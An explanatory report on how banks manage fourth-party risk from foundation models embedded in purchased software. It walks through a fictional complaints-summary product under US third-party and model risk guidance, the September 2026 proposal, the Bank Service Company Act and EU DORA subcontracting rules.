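# Managing fourth-party risk from foundation models inside purchased software

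## How a foundation model becomes a bank's fourth party

Banks buy much of their software from companies that buy services in turn. A firm that sells a bank a program for handling customer complaints may rent its servers from one company and send its emails through another. Risk managers call the seller a *third party* (the bank and its customers are the first two) and the seller's direct suppliers *fourth parties*. Cloud hosts are the familiar example, and AI suppliers are a newer one. Software companies now add AI features to products that banks already use, and they often rent the AI from a specialist instead of building it. The bank then relies on an AI model that it did not choose, run by a company with which it has no contract.

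The AI is usually a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose model on which many companies build products. It takes written instructions and returns text, so one model can shorten a complaint letter, answer a question about tax law and write computer code. A *model provider* is a company that develops such a model or serves it to others; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. An *embedded model* is a foundation model that works inside a purchased product and that the buyer did not select. Small banks encounter these models mostly through their vendors, the companies that sell them software, because they depend on vendors to keep up with AI (Ni, 2026, *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI*).

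### Who counts as a fourth party

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, published common definitions in *Enhancing Third-Party Risk Management and Oversight* (2023). A third-party provider serves a bank under a formal arrangement, a fourth-party provider serves the third party, and *nth party* is the general term for companies further down the chain. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, does not distinguish fourth parties from those further down the chain. Its *Principles for the sound management of third-party risk* (2025) applies the term *nth party* to every service provider in the supply chain of a bank's third party, whether or not it is formally a subcontractor. The committee treats nth parties separately because the bank has no direct relationship with them.

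US regulators distinguish third parties from fourth parties less sharply. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023) covers any business arrangement between a bank and another entity "by contract or otherwise", and the agencies note that such a relationship can exist without a contract or payment. They use one word, "subcontractors", for the suppliers and other organisations that help a third party. The 2023 guidance still applies, but the agencies proposed a replacement on September 11, 2026, which Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes. They are taking comments until December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

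A model provider that answers requests from a vendor's software fits all of these definitions, because the vendor needs the provider's service to deliver its own. The greater difficulty is that the bank may not know the provider is there. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses over 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organisations that supply, finance or use AI. The map leaves out private deals, and vendors rarely announce that they have subscribed to a model.

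### One complaint, step by step

A fictional bank handles 20,000 complaints a month in a product it bought from a software vendor. The product stores letters and call notes, assigns cases to staff and tracks deadlines. It contained no AI when the bank bought it. Then, in a routine update, the vendor adds a five-line summary at the top of each case. To produce the summaries, the vendor opened an account with a model provider, and its software calls the provider's model over the internet. The bank's annual questionnaire may well miss the change. IANS Research's *How Banking CISOs are Getting Ahead of Third-Party Risk in 2026* (2026) counts embedded models among the risks that traditional questionnaires cannot reveal.

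An employee opens a complaint from a customer who says the bank charged her twice for one overdraft and ignored her letters about it. The employee's browser requests the case from the vendor's application. This step is not new, because the vendor has always held the complaint text under its contract with the bank.

The application now assembles a message for the model from the customer's letters, the call notes and, in front of them, a block of instructions that the vendor wrote and the employee never sees. These tell the model to summarise the complaint in five lines, list every grievance, keep the language neutral and not propose compensation. Developers call this block a system prompt. The summary depends heavily on it, so if the vendor deletes the words "list every grievance", the summaries can change for every bank that uses the product.

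The vendor's server sends the message to the provider's API, the interface through which the provider's computers accept requests from other companies' software. The request includes the vendor's account key and the name of the model the vendor wants, so the provider sees it as coming from the vendor. The bank has no account with the provider and is identified only if its name appears in the customer's letter, which it usually will.

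The model runs in a data centre that may belong to the provider or to a cloud host, such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure. It generates the summary a fragment at a time, and the summary returns by the same route as the request. The provider may screen the text for prohibited content. The vendor's application formats it and probably stores a copy with the case. The employee reads five lines instead of four pages and picks a category for the complaint.

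| Stage | Who can see the complaint | Who can change the summary | Contract in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's screen | Bank | Employee, by correcting it afterwards | Bank and vendor |
| Vendor's application, outbound | Vendor | Vendor, through the hidden instructions and the choice of model | Bank and vendor |
| Provider's interface and model | Provider; how long it keeps the text depends on its terms with the vendor | Provider, through the model version and its own filters | Vendor and provider |
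| Cloud host, if separate | Host, as far as encryption and access rules allow | Normally nobody, though an outage stops the summaries | Provider and host |
| Vendor's application, on return | Vendor | Vendor, through formatting and filtering | Bank and vendor |

The complaint passes through four organisations linked by three contracts, and the bank has signed one of those contracts. If the summary leaves out the ignored letters, the bank can take that up with the vendor. The vendor can rewrite its instructions or complain to the provider, but it cannot see much of the model either. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes application developers as sending inputs and receiving outputs without necessarily having any insight into how the model works. Thomson Reuters makes the same point about banks, which use models whose providers do not disclose the training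 data, architecture or parameters. If the bank asks what data went into the model, the vendor may not know. The bank is still responsible, since the US agencies hold that using a third party does not diminish its responsibility.

### Cases where the label is harder to apply

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) distinguishes between complete public releases of models, restricted access through an interface, and exclusive partnerships with other firms. How the vendor obtained its model determines who the bank's fourth party is, and sometimes whether there is one.

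Suppose the complaints vendor uses an *open-weight* model, meaning one whose parameters the developer publishes for download, and runs it on its own servers. No complaint leaves the vendor, and no outside company is involved when the employee opens a case. The Basel Committee defines an nth party as a service provider, and a developer that published a file is hardly providing the vendor with a service. The model is a component, much like an open-source database. However, the committee and the Financial Stability Board both define the supply chain more widely, to include entities that provide "other inputs", which seems to cover the developer. The sensible reading is that this product has no subcontractor for the model at run time but does have a component that somebody should test. Any flaws come with the file, and the developer probably has no duty to warn the vendor about them. The vendor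 does benefit from having a file that stays the same until the vendor replaces it.

Small changes to that set-up reintroduce a fourth party. If the vendor rents its servers, the cloud host is a fourth party, as it would be for any software. If the vendor calls the same open-weight model through a company that runs it for paying customers, that company is a model provider and receives every complaint. A vendor that says only that it uses "an open model" therefore hasn't told the bank the main point, which is where the model runs.

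A vendor that built its own model is both a third party and a model developer. Fraud detection is the classic example. An opinion piece in Security Magazine argues that no mid-size bank sees enough fraud to train a model as well as a vendor that pools data from hundreds of institutions. The bank at least has a contract with the company that controls the model, but it may not learn any more about the model as a result. The same piece describes vendors' fraud scores that nobody in the room can explain.

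A vendor may also say "our own model" when it has only fine-tuned a provider's model, which means training it further on the vendor's own data. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes firms that do this and sell the result as their own specialised product, including two that fine-tuned OpenAI's models with proprietary legal data. In the arrangement it describes, the provider supplies both the base model and the computing power for the fine-tuning. If the finished model still runs on the provider's systems, the provider is a fourth party, whatever the vendor calls the product.

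When a bank contracts with the model provider directly, the provider is a third party. This is clear when the bank's own staff build something on the model. It is less clear when a vendor lets the bank connect its own provider account to the vendor's product, because the bank then has a contract with the provider while the vendor still writes the hidden instructions. The same provider can also be both a third party and a fourth party to one bank. For example, the bank might have a contract for a staff chat assistant while its complaints vendor calls the same provider through the vendor's own account. The terms the bank negotiated for the assistant, such as a promise to delete data quickly, do not cover complaint text that the vendor sends under the vendor's terms. This is probably the easiest case to get wrong, because the provider is already on the bank's approved list.

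The American agencies do not seem to treat every embedded provider as a third party, though their phrase "by contract or otherwise" could be read that broadly. They address subcontractors separately, and when banks and other commenters objected that banks have no relationship with subcontractors and no leverage over them, the agencies revised the text to focus on how the third party oversees its own subcontractors.

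The last awkward case is a cloud company that resells another firm's model. The complaints vendor signs with the cloud company, which makes the cloud company the fourth party and the model's developer an nth party one link further away. The developer decides which versions exist, and the cloud company decides which of them to offer. If the bank also rents servers from the cloud company, that company is a third party for those services. Cen and colleagues find that firms commonly host, train models and distribute applications all at once, so they treat the supply chain as a network rather than a straight line. Who can read the complaints and who can alter the model matter more to a bank than whether the developer is the fourth or the fifth party.

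### How a model differs from an ordinary subcontractor

Banks have long relied on subcontractors they did not choose. In some ways, a model provider is like the company that hosts the complaints vendor's database, since both hold customer data and can fail.

Unlike a database, a foundation model generally does not return the same result every time. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments of text and the software draws one, so two summaries of the same letter can diverge after a few words. OpenAI tells developers that outputs are "by their nature variable". Mostly this only changes the phrasing, but occasionally the summary omits a grievance. If that happened in one summary out of 200 (an invented rate, for scale), the fictional bank would have 100 defective summaries a month. Service contracts with hosting companies tend to measure uptime, and the model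 could be up all month and still produce all 100. An outsourced call centre's work varies too, but its supervisors can listen in and retrain the staff. The vendor can only reword its instructions to the model, test again, or switch models.

The model can also change without any change to the vendor's code. Providers distinguish between a *model snapshot*, which is a fixed and dated version, and a general name that points to whichever snapshot the provider currently prefers. In the developer forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a developer asked when the name gpt-4o had begun pointing to the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06. OpenAI warns that the same messages could work differently on that snapshot than on its predecessor from May 2024. A vendor whose software used only the general name would have switched snapshots without editing its code. OpenAI still makes such changes,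 and its *Changelog* lists a June 24, 2026 update to the snapshot behind the name chat-latest.

Naming a dated snapshot prevents the silent switch only until the provider retires that snapshot. Software buyers often cannot tell which kind of name the vendor used. In the forum post *Which version of GPT-40 is used in Replit's AI integrations?*, a customer of the software company Replit had to ask whether its product used a dated snapshot or the general name. The customer feared that the general name would stop working in April 2026.

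The provider's model serves many products. The complaints summary is a tiny part of what it does, and the provider does not test new versions on it. OpenAI explained in 2023, in a passage that a developer quotes in *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, that it judges a new model on many metrics and that some tasks may get worse even when most improve. It gave this as its reason for letting customers stay on a fixed version. The bank's document-search tool and its coding assistant, bought from two other vendors, may call the same model, and neither vendor has any reason to know about the complaints product. The Basel Committee's examples of concentration risk include several third parties that depend on one key nth party. Cloud hosts also create shared dependence, but moving customers to new servers seldom changes what the complaints product writes.

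## What US bank rules require for a vendor's subcontractors

No federal bank rule deals specifically with foundation models inside purchased software. The fictional bank has to work out its duties for the complaints summary from general guidance on vendors, guidance on statistical models that excludes this kind of AI, and some older laws. The vendor guidance matters most. Three agencies issued it together in June 2023: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks; the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state banks; and the Federal Reserve, which supervises its member state banks and the companies that own banks.

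### The 2023 guidance

The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC start from the principle that using a vendor does not reduce a bank's responsibility to operate safely and soundly and to obey the law. If a summary produced by the vendor's software omits a customer's complaint and nobody answers it, the regulators will treat that as the bank's failure, even if the bank has a claim against the vendor.

The agencies expect a bank to put more effort into vendors that support higher-risk work, including what they call *critical activities*. These are activities that could expose the bank to significant risk if the vendor falls short, or that could significantly affect customers or the bank's finances or operations. Each bank decides which of its activities are critical. At the fictional bank, complaint handling looks critical because it affects customers, but the full letters stay in the case file, so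 the bank could reasonably rate a five-line summary as an office convenience. The rating matters because the agencies reserve their more demanding suggestions for higher-risk work.

They then describe five stages of the relationship, which they call a life cycle. The bank plans the purchase, investigates the vendor (due diligence), negotiates a contract, monitors the vendor's work and eventually ends the relationship. Each stage has a list of things to consider. The due diligence list has fourteen headings, from the vendor's finances to its insurance, and the contract list has seventeen.

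A life cycle works less well when a vendor adds a supplier partway through. The complaints vendor added its summary in a routine update after the bank had finished due diligence and signed the contract, so only the monitoring stage was still under way. The agencies' list for that stage includes changes in the vendor's agreements with other companies and its use of subcontractors, so a bank that followed the list would have asked about them. The agencies also suggest reviewing signed contracts periodically and renegotiating if new risks appear, though a vendor may not want to change its standard contract for one customer.

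### What the agencies suggest for subcontractors

A bank's main task with subcontractors is to evaluate the vendor that hires them. During due diligence, the bank considers how much work the vendor subcontracts, how it selects and oversees its subcontractors, and whether it ensures they have effective controls. The agencies add that a subcontractor's location can create risk, and so can relying on a single provider for several activities.

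For the complaints vendor, this general language raises fairly concrete questions. Did anyone compare providers before opening the account? Who reads the provider's notices? If the summaries began to leave out grievances, would the vendor notice before its customers did?

Two other headings in the due diligence list may matter as much for a model. Under information systems, the agencies suggest that the bank review how the vendor keeps an accurate inventory of its technology and contractors. A vendor that does this well can at least say which model it uses. Under contractual arrangements, the agencies want the bank to obtain and evaluate information about the vendor's binding arrangements with subcontractors, because those arrangements may create risks for the bank or its customers or pass risks on to them. This takes the bank's review past the vendor, as far as the vendor's contract with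 the model provider. For the complaints product, the relevant terms are those on which the provider keeps the complaint text and the cap on the provider's liability.

In the contract list, subcontracting has a heading of its own. The agencies explain that subcontracting adds risk because the bank has no direct relationship with the subcontractor and so has less control. They suggest that the bank consider:

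- when and how the vendor must tell the bank that it uses, or intends to use, a subcontractor
- whether the bank prohibits particular subcontractors
- whether the vendor needs the bank's consent before it passes on its obligations
- who is liable for what the subcontractor does, and who pays for extra monitoring
- whether the bank can leave without penalty if the vendor's subcontracting breaks the contract

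Other headings also cover independent audits that include relevant subcontractors, and limits on using customer information that apply to both the vendor and its subcontractors.

A clause requiring notice of *intended* subcontractor use would have obliged the fictional bank's vendor to disclose its model provider before sending it the first complaint. But a vendor may think of its model provider as a subscription, like its email service, rather than as a subcontractor. The agencies use "subcontractor" broadly enough to include such suppliers, and a bank that copies this broad meaning into its contract prevents a dispute over whether the clause applies.

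Where subcontracting is "integral to the activity", the agencies suggest more detailed obligations, such as reports on whether the subcontractor meets its performance measures, its audit results and its compliance with the law. It isn't obvious whether a model provider is integral to a complaints product that worked for years without one. It probably isn't on the day of the update, but it probably is a year later if employees have stopped opening the letters and the bank has cut the team because the work goes faster. The bank would have to notice this change in its own habits, since the vendor's contract and software need not change.

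The agencies also recognize that a vendor may refuse to share information or may lack permission to share it. In that case, the bank should record what it could not find out, understand the resulting risk, and then look for other information, add controls or consider another vendor. For example, a bank is within the guidance if it notes in the file that the vendor will not name its model provider and has employees check a sample of summaries against the letters, but not if it leaves the answer blank and does nothing more.

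### What "non-binding" means in an examination

The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC state in a footnote that supervisory guidance lacks the force of law and imposes no new requirements. They repeated this in 2023 after receiving 82 comment letters on their draft. They report that some commenters found the draft too prescriptive and others asked for minimum standards. An examiner therefore has no legal basis for penalising the fictional bank merely because its contract lacks a subcontracting clause.

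The laws underlying the guidance are binding. The agencies can take enforcement action over violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices by the bank or its third party. Examiners typically test transactions and assess whether management can oversee the bank's vendors. They also typically discuss weaknesses with senior managers and the board, and consider the findings when rating the bank. For example, an examiner could compare fifty complaint letters with the replies. If several grievances went unanswered, the examiner would ask why, and the missing clause would be part of the explanation. So the guidance matters mostly as a description of what a careful bank does.

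Some banks say that examiners treat the guidance as a fixed checklist. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies* (2026), written with three other trade groups, followed a roundtable of banks, technology companies and current and former regulators. Participants described this practice and said its strictness depended on the agency, the region or even the individual in charge. These accounts come from the supervised side and aren't backed by a count of cases, but they are plausible because a list of seventeen contract headings is easy to use as a checklist.

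Examiners may have less room to do this in future. On August 27, 2026, the OCC and the FDIC issued a final rule that defines "unsafe or unsound practice" and sets standards for Matters Requiring Attention, the findings examiners use to direct a bank's management to fix a problem. PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026) describes the result as a higher bar. The Federal Reserve did not join the two agencies in issuing the rule.

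The agencies' Interagency Guidelines Establishing Information Security Standards, adopted under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, are enforceable and require a bank to bind its service providers by contract to protect customer information. The guidelines define a service provider as a company that gets access to that information by serving the bank *directly*. The complaints vendor fits the definition, but this firmer duty does not extend to the model provider, which serves the vendor. Protection of the letters on the model provider's computers depends on what the vendor negotiated with it, which the bank can influence only through its own contract with the vendor.

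Banks that hold a New York licence must also follow the state's cybersecurity regulation. On October 21, 2025, the New York State Department of Financial Services sent the firms it regulates a letter explaining how to manage vendors under that regulation. McDermott Will & Schulte's *NYDFS clarifies expectations for third-party cybersecurity risk management* (2025) notes that the department named AI providers among the sources of risk. Fisher Phillips' *NY Dept of Financial Services Issues Guidance to Covered Entities* lists related contract terms, including notice within 72 hours after a vendor determines that a cybersecurity incident has occurred, and has a separate item for subcontractors, which it calls fourth parties. These terms help if the provider leaks the complaint letters, but they don't cover a summary that leaves out a grievance, because that is not a cybersecurity incident.

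### The proposal of September 2026

The National Credit Union Administration has joined the three agencies in proposing a replacement for the 2023 guidance. According to Morrison Foerster, the agencies call the existing guidance "overly detailed" and shift the focus to material financial risks and violations of law. They will rescind the 2023 guidance once the new text is final. The Federal Reserve has also proposed a guide for the traditional community banks it supervises, with the same December 16 deadline for comments, according to Newsroom America.

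| | 2023 guidance (in force) | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Five life-cycle stages with lists of factors | Four components: identify and assess risks; oversee them in proportion to their significance; make informed decisions about which residual risks to accept; govern the process |
| Relationships that need the closest oversight | Those that support higher-risk work, including "critical activities" with significant effects on customers, finances or operations | "Higher-risk" relationships: disruption could cause a non-trivial violation of law, or could materially harm the bank's financial condition and is materially likely |
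| Inventory | A complete list of third-party relationships | A list "may be useful"; the bank may skip extensive records for limited-risk relationships such as clerical or office support |
| Examiners | Scope of review follows risk and complexity | Examiners also consider the bank's "reasonable judgment"; departure from the guidance alone should not lead to supervisory action |

The new "higher-risk" test matters most for an embedded model. Under the 2023 text, a significant effect on customers is enough to make an activity critical. The proposed definition does not list customer impact separately, so harm to customers counts only if it involves a breach of law or materially damages the bank's finances. Poor complaint summaries are unlikely to threaten the finances of a bank that receives 20,000 complaints a month.

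The legal part of the test could still cover the defective summaries. Suppose the customer who wrote about the overdraft also mentions, on page three, a debit card payment that she never made. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments, a bank generally has ten business days to investigate such an error after the customer reports it. If the summary omits that sentence and the employee files the letter as a fee complaint, the bank can miss the deadline without knowing it existed. One missed deadline might be considered trivial, but a steady run of them, at anything like the hypothetical rate of 100 defective summaries a month, would not.

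The word "disrupted" is harder to apply. Software buyers normally use it for an outage, but an outage would be this product's least harmful failure, since the employee would read the letter as before. The damaging failure is a summary that arrives on time and reads well but leaves something out. A bank could read "disruption" broadly enough to include bad output, and the agencies could settle the question with a sentence in the final text.

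Morrison Foerster also reports that the proposal omits the lists of factors for contract negotiation and ongoing monitoring. The contract list includes the 2023 suggestions on subcontracting clauses. Banks can keep using these suggestions, and many will have them in their templates, but they would no longer have an official text to cite in negotiations. At the roundtable behind the Consumer Bankers Association report in May, banks explained that the detail in the 2023 guidance gave them authority to demand information from vendors, and participants worried about losing that leverage. The trade groups asked the agencies to keep the detail and train examiners to apply it sensibly. Four months later, the agencies largely agreed with the trade groups that supervision had become a matter of ticking boxes, but proposed to cut the detail.

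Less detailed inventories create a similar but smaller problem. A bank might plausibly class a meeting transcription tool as office support and record little about it, even though the tool may send the text of every meeting to a model provider. A bank that classifies vendors by how routine their products sound will overlook some of the places where a model handles its data.

Deferring to the bank's judgment is more defensible. When the agencies were drafting the 2023 guidance, some commenters suggested letting banks explicitly accept the risk of a relationship instead of doing full due diligence. The proposal's third component, on residual risk, moves in that direction. The agencies also recognise that a financial technology vendor may not be allowed to share information, and that other factors may make up for the missing information. The fictional bank might record that the vendor's agreement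 with its provider is confidential, that employees must open the original letter before closing a case, and that it accepts the remaining risk. An examiner should respect that decision. But if a bank never learned of the model, it has made no judgment for an examiner to defer to.

The agencies also mention that banks can share the work, for instance through a consortium or a standard-setting organisation. The FDIC is trying to create such an organisation. Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026) describes a planned independent body that would help certify whether bank vendors meet the federal guidelines on third-party risk. Vendors could then answer one set of questions, and answer it better than they would hundreds of questionnaires. How much a certificate would reveal about an embedded model depends on whether the standard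 covers such models and how often the certifier reassesses the vendor.

### Why the model risk guidance does not cover the summary

Banks also have guidance on models in an older sense, such as credit scores and forecasts of loan losses. Its central practice is *validation*, an independent check that a model is fit for how the bank uses it. The agencies replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026 (FDIC, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance*, 2026); the Federal Reserve's version is known as SR 26-2. The new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It includes principles for models that a bank buys from vendors, including how they are validated. But it excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence.

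The model risk guidance therefore covers only part of the complaints product. If the vendor also gives each case a priority score from 1 to 100, which a statistical formula calculates from past complaints, the guidance covers that score. The bank would want evidence that high-scoring cases turn out to be the serious ones, and it would keep checking. The guidance doesn't cover the five-line summary next to the score, although the summary probably has more influence on what the employee does and is harder to check, since there is no single right answer to compare it with.

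The 2023 third-party guidance, and later its replacement, therefore covers the summary, because the summary is part of a vendor's service, whatever technology produces it. The guidance offers less help with testing. Its closest suggestions are to include performance measures in contracts, review reports on the vendor's performance and, in some circumstances, test the vendor's own controls. The duties to answer customers, meet legal deadlines and operate soundly apply in any case.

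The bank can and should apply the validation principles to the summary, since it doesn't need official guidance to check a sample of letters against their summaries. Getting the vendor to help is harder. One participant in the May roundtable cited the exclusion of generative and agentic AI as the type of change that could damage a bank's vendor programme. A bank could previously tell a vendor that regulators expected evidence of testing for any model, but the vendor can now reply that this particular guidance does not apply.

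Examiners can still scrutinize banks' use of AI even if one document leaves it out. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools for making sure that banks' AI systems operate safely. The agencies had promised to follow the April guidance with a request for information on banks' use of AI. That request was not among the five bulletins that the OCC published between September 2 and September 11, 2026, which included the third-party proposal (OCC, *2026 Bulletins*, 2026).

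### How far down the chain the duty reaches

Under the 2023 guidance, a bank mainly judges how its vendor handles subcontractors. The agencies suggest closer scrutiny if a subcontractor is integral to the work, but how much closer is unclear. The four trade groups behind the May report want the agencies to settle this by limiting direct oversight to companies that have a contract with the bank.

They argue partly that banks have too many subcontractors to follow. Nearly every engagement now involves them. In an invented example, a bank with 300 vendors that each rely on ten companies would have up to 3,000 relationships, and those companies have suppliers too. The second argument is that banks often cannot see these companies. Roundtable participants said a bank would face legal obstacles even in asking to review a contract between its vendor and the vendor's supplier, whereas the vendor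 chose the supplier, pays it and can stop using it.

Under their proposal, the bank would examine the vendor's programme for managing subcontractors and make sure that each company in the chain imposes the bank's expectations on the next. The bank would stay responsible for the outcome. The groups also ask regulators not to criticise banks for failing to obtain information that no vendor sells or shares. They prefer the American approach to those of the European Union and Singapore, where participants found the duties for subcontractors too rigid.

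Three of the groups behind this argument represent banks or financial technology companies that would have less to do if regulators accepted it. The roundtable's participants also included Anthropic, a model provider that would receive fewer questions, although taking part did not imply endorsement. Much of the argument holds despite these interests. A small bank that sent Anthropic or OpenAI a questionnaire about a complaints product would learn very little, because neither company knows how the vendor's software uses its model. The agencies had already moved towards the trade groups' position in 2023, when they rewrote the text on subcontractors after similar objections.

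A bank that relies on reviewing a vendor's programme for overseeing subcontractors can miss errors in a model's output. Such programmes grew up around hosting companies and data processors, so they tend to collect security certificates and uptime figures. The complaints vendor might have a current certificate for everything its provider does and never have compared a summary with a letter. The bank would review the programme and find it sound. Supervising the provider directly would not have caught the fault either. Only the vendor and the bank are in a position to test the product on complaints, so one of them has to do it.

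The cascade works only if each company can impose terms on the next. A vendor with forty employees and a standard account at a large model provider probably accepts the provider's terms as they stand. The expectations then don't reach the provider, and the vendor has promised the bank something it cannot obtain. A review of the vendor's programme could show this, but only if the reviewer reads the provider's terms or a faithful summary of them. The 2023 suggestion to obtain information about the vendor's binding arrangements is therefore worth keeping, because a vendor can often describe a contract that it cannot hand over.

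No vendor's programme can show that several of the bank's products share one provider. Only the bank can spot the overlap, and to do so it must know the names of companies it has no contract with.

The trade groups are right that a bank should not try to supervise a model provider, and the agencies could say so plainly. But the groups' rule is too lenient if it also excuses the bank from knowing who the provider is, on what terms it holds customers' data, and whether the product works. A bank can learn these things without a relationship with the provider, but it needs a vendor that answers its questions, which some banks find hard to get.

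### What the regulators can examine themselves

Regulators may be able to examine suppliers that banks cannot see into. Under the federal Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a bank has another company perform certain services for it, by contract or otherwise, the bank's regulator may examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. These services include clerical, bookkeeping, statistical and similar functions. Storing and sorting complaint letters seems clerical, so the Act probably covers the complaints vendor. The bank must also notify its regulator of the arrangement within thirty days of signing the contract or of the start of the service, whichever comes first.

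Whether the Act covers the model provider is debatable. The words "or otherwise" favour a broad reading, since the Act does not require a contract between the bank and the company that does the work. The provider also writes the summaries that the bank uses. But it sells a general service to the vendor and may never have heard of the bank. The agencies refer to the Act more modestly in their 2023 guidance, saying that they may examine what a third party does on a bank's behalf when circumstances warrant. They suggest that contracts with vendors mention this, but a clause in the vendor's contract does not by itself bind the provider.

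The trade groups' longer-term ideas include using the Act to hold vendors to account. This appeals to banks because one examination of a vendor that serves 500 banks could replace 500 separate attempts to investigate it, and a vendor is less likely to ignore a regulator than a small customer. In January 2026, the American Bankers Association made a related request, urging the OCC to modernise how it supervises third-party risk and examines providers (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA offers recommendations for improving third-party supervision*, 2026).

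The association was replying to a request for information from the OCC (2025) about community banks' relationships with their *core service providers* and other essential vendors. A core service provider runs a bank's central systems, such as the ledger that records every deposit and loan. Small banks rarely build these systems themselves, and replacing one is a large and risky project.

On September 11, 2026, the agencies proposed the new third-party guidance and issued a statement on core providers. The OCC's bulletin describes the statement's subject as risk-based supervision of certain services. Campbell (2026), in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, reports that the regulators want more supervisory oversight of these firms because they sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence. Campbell calls the document a proposed rule, but the agencies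 call it a statement, which is weaker. In *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace* (2026), PYMNTS interprets the statement as recognizing that a community bank becomes dependent on its core provider when the bank lacks the power to negotiate.

For embedded models, this is the most promising federal step, though a narrow one. A core provider can add an AI assistant to the system a small bank runs on, and the bank can't easily refuse the update or leave. An examiner who visits the core provider can ask which model it uses, what the provider's terms are and who tested the assistant, and can expect an answer. The complaints vendor is not a core provider, so unless a regulator uses its general power under the 1962 Act, the fictional bank will have to ask the vendor those questions itself.

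## Rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Singapore

If the fictional bank were in Dublin, binding law would set most of its duties towards the complaints vendor. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied across the European Union since January 2025. It governs how banks, insurers and other financial firms manage technology risk, report incidents, test their systems and deal with suppliers of information and communication technology (ICT). DORA requires a bank to have a contract clause on subcontractors, whereas American agencies only suggest that it consider one.

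### The register and the compulsory contract terms

Every bank under DORA keeps a register of its contracts for ICT services and gives it to its supervisor on request. In the register, the bank marks the contracts that support a *critical or important function*. A function qualifies if its disruption would materially impair the bank's finances or the continuity of its services, or if its "discontinued, defective or failed performance" would materially impair the bank's compliance with its licence or financial services law.

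That label determines how far down the chain the register goes. For an ordinary contract, the bank lists only the vendor. If the contract supports a critical or important function, the bank also lists subcontractors and ranks each company by its distance from the bank. It need not list every subcontractor. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025), which supplements DORA on subcontracting, directs banks to those that "effectively underpin" the service, including any whose disruption would impair its security or continuity. The register therefore has no fixed depth, and it can include a cloud host two links away but leave out the company that sends the vendor's newsletters.

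DORA also requires every ICT contract to describe the service, state where the supplier processes data, protect that data and provide for its return, and set out when the bank can terminate. The contract must also state whether the supplier may subcontract a service that supports a critical or important function, and on what conditions. Contracts that support such a function must also include precise performance targets, notice of developments that could materially affect the service, contingency plans, an exit period, and rights to inspect and audit the supplier. If an inspection would affect the supplier's other customers, the parties can agree on another form of assurance, which matters for a model provider that serves thousands of companies from the same computers.

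The performance targets must be quantitative and qualitative. A bank could therefore ask for a target on the complaint summaries themselves, such as the share that omit a grievance, as well as the usual uptime figure. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), a note for AI companies that sell to European financial firms, predicts that DORA will keep shaping the due diligence and contract duties that customers impose on these companies, in proportion to the risk.

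### When the vendor changes its subcontractors

The delegated regulation took effect in July 2025 and applies only to services that support critical or important functions. Before signing a contract, the bank must decide whether the vendor may subcontract such a service at all. It can then sign only if it has assessed that certain conditions are met. The vendor must be able to identify its subcontractors and tell the bank about them. The bank must have enough expertise and staff to monitor the risks of the subcontracted service. The subcontractor must grant the bank and its supervisors the same rights of access and inspection that the vendor grants.

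After signing, the vendor must tell the bank about any intended material change to its subcontracting "well in time" for the bank to assess it. The contract must set a reasonable notice period, but the European Commission does not specify a number of days. During that period, the bank assesses how the change affects its risk and whether the vendor can still meet its obligations. If the change exceeds the bank's risk tolerance, the bank must object and ask for modifications before the period ends.

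The vendor may go ahead only once the bank has approved the change or the period has ended without an objection. A bank that lets vendors' notices collect in a shared mailbox can therefore lose its chance to object without anyone having made a decision.

The bank can include in the contract a right to terminate if the vendor makes the change despite the bank's objection, makes it without approval before the notice period ends, or subcontracts a service without the contract's explicit permission. These rights are in addition to DORA's general grounds for termination, such as a significant breach of contract.

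Terminating the contract over a five-line summary is disproportionate, because the bank would have to replace the system that holds every open complaint to avoid the new subcontractor. The right to object before the change is more useful, because the vendor can often resolve the objection easily. For example, it could let the bank switch the summaries off, or keep the bank's letters out of the model until the bank has finished its assessment.

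### The article the Commission removed

An earlier draft, finalised in the summer of 2024 by the three European Supervisory Authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets, went further. According to Linklaters' *Commission rejects DORA subcontracting rules*, its Article 5 would have required contracts that let the bank monitor the ICT supply chain and see the contract documents between the vendor and its subcontractors. Banks could, where appropriate, have relied on the vendor's information for this monitoring, though, according to Dillon Eustace's *The European Commission rejects the RTS on subcontracting under DORA*.

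The Commission rejected the draft because of this article. Under DORA, the authorities had to specify what a bank must determine and assess when a vendor subcontracts. According to an opinion by the European Supervisory Authorities (2025), the Commission considered that monitoring the chain fell outside that task because the requirements were not specifically linked to the conditions for subcontracting. The objection concerned the authorities' legal powers, not the merits of monitoring. The Commission still wrote in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, that it is essential for banks to identify the overall chain of subcontractors behind critical or important functions.

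For the complaints product, the main loss is the right to see the vendor's agreement with its model provider, including how long the provider keeps customers' letters. The bank can still argue for a summary of the terms, because the vendor must be able to supply all the information the bank may need for its assessment. The American guidance of 2023 is not binding, but it is now more explicit on this point than the European regulation.

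### The complaints product under DORA

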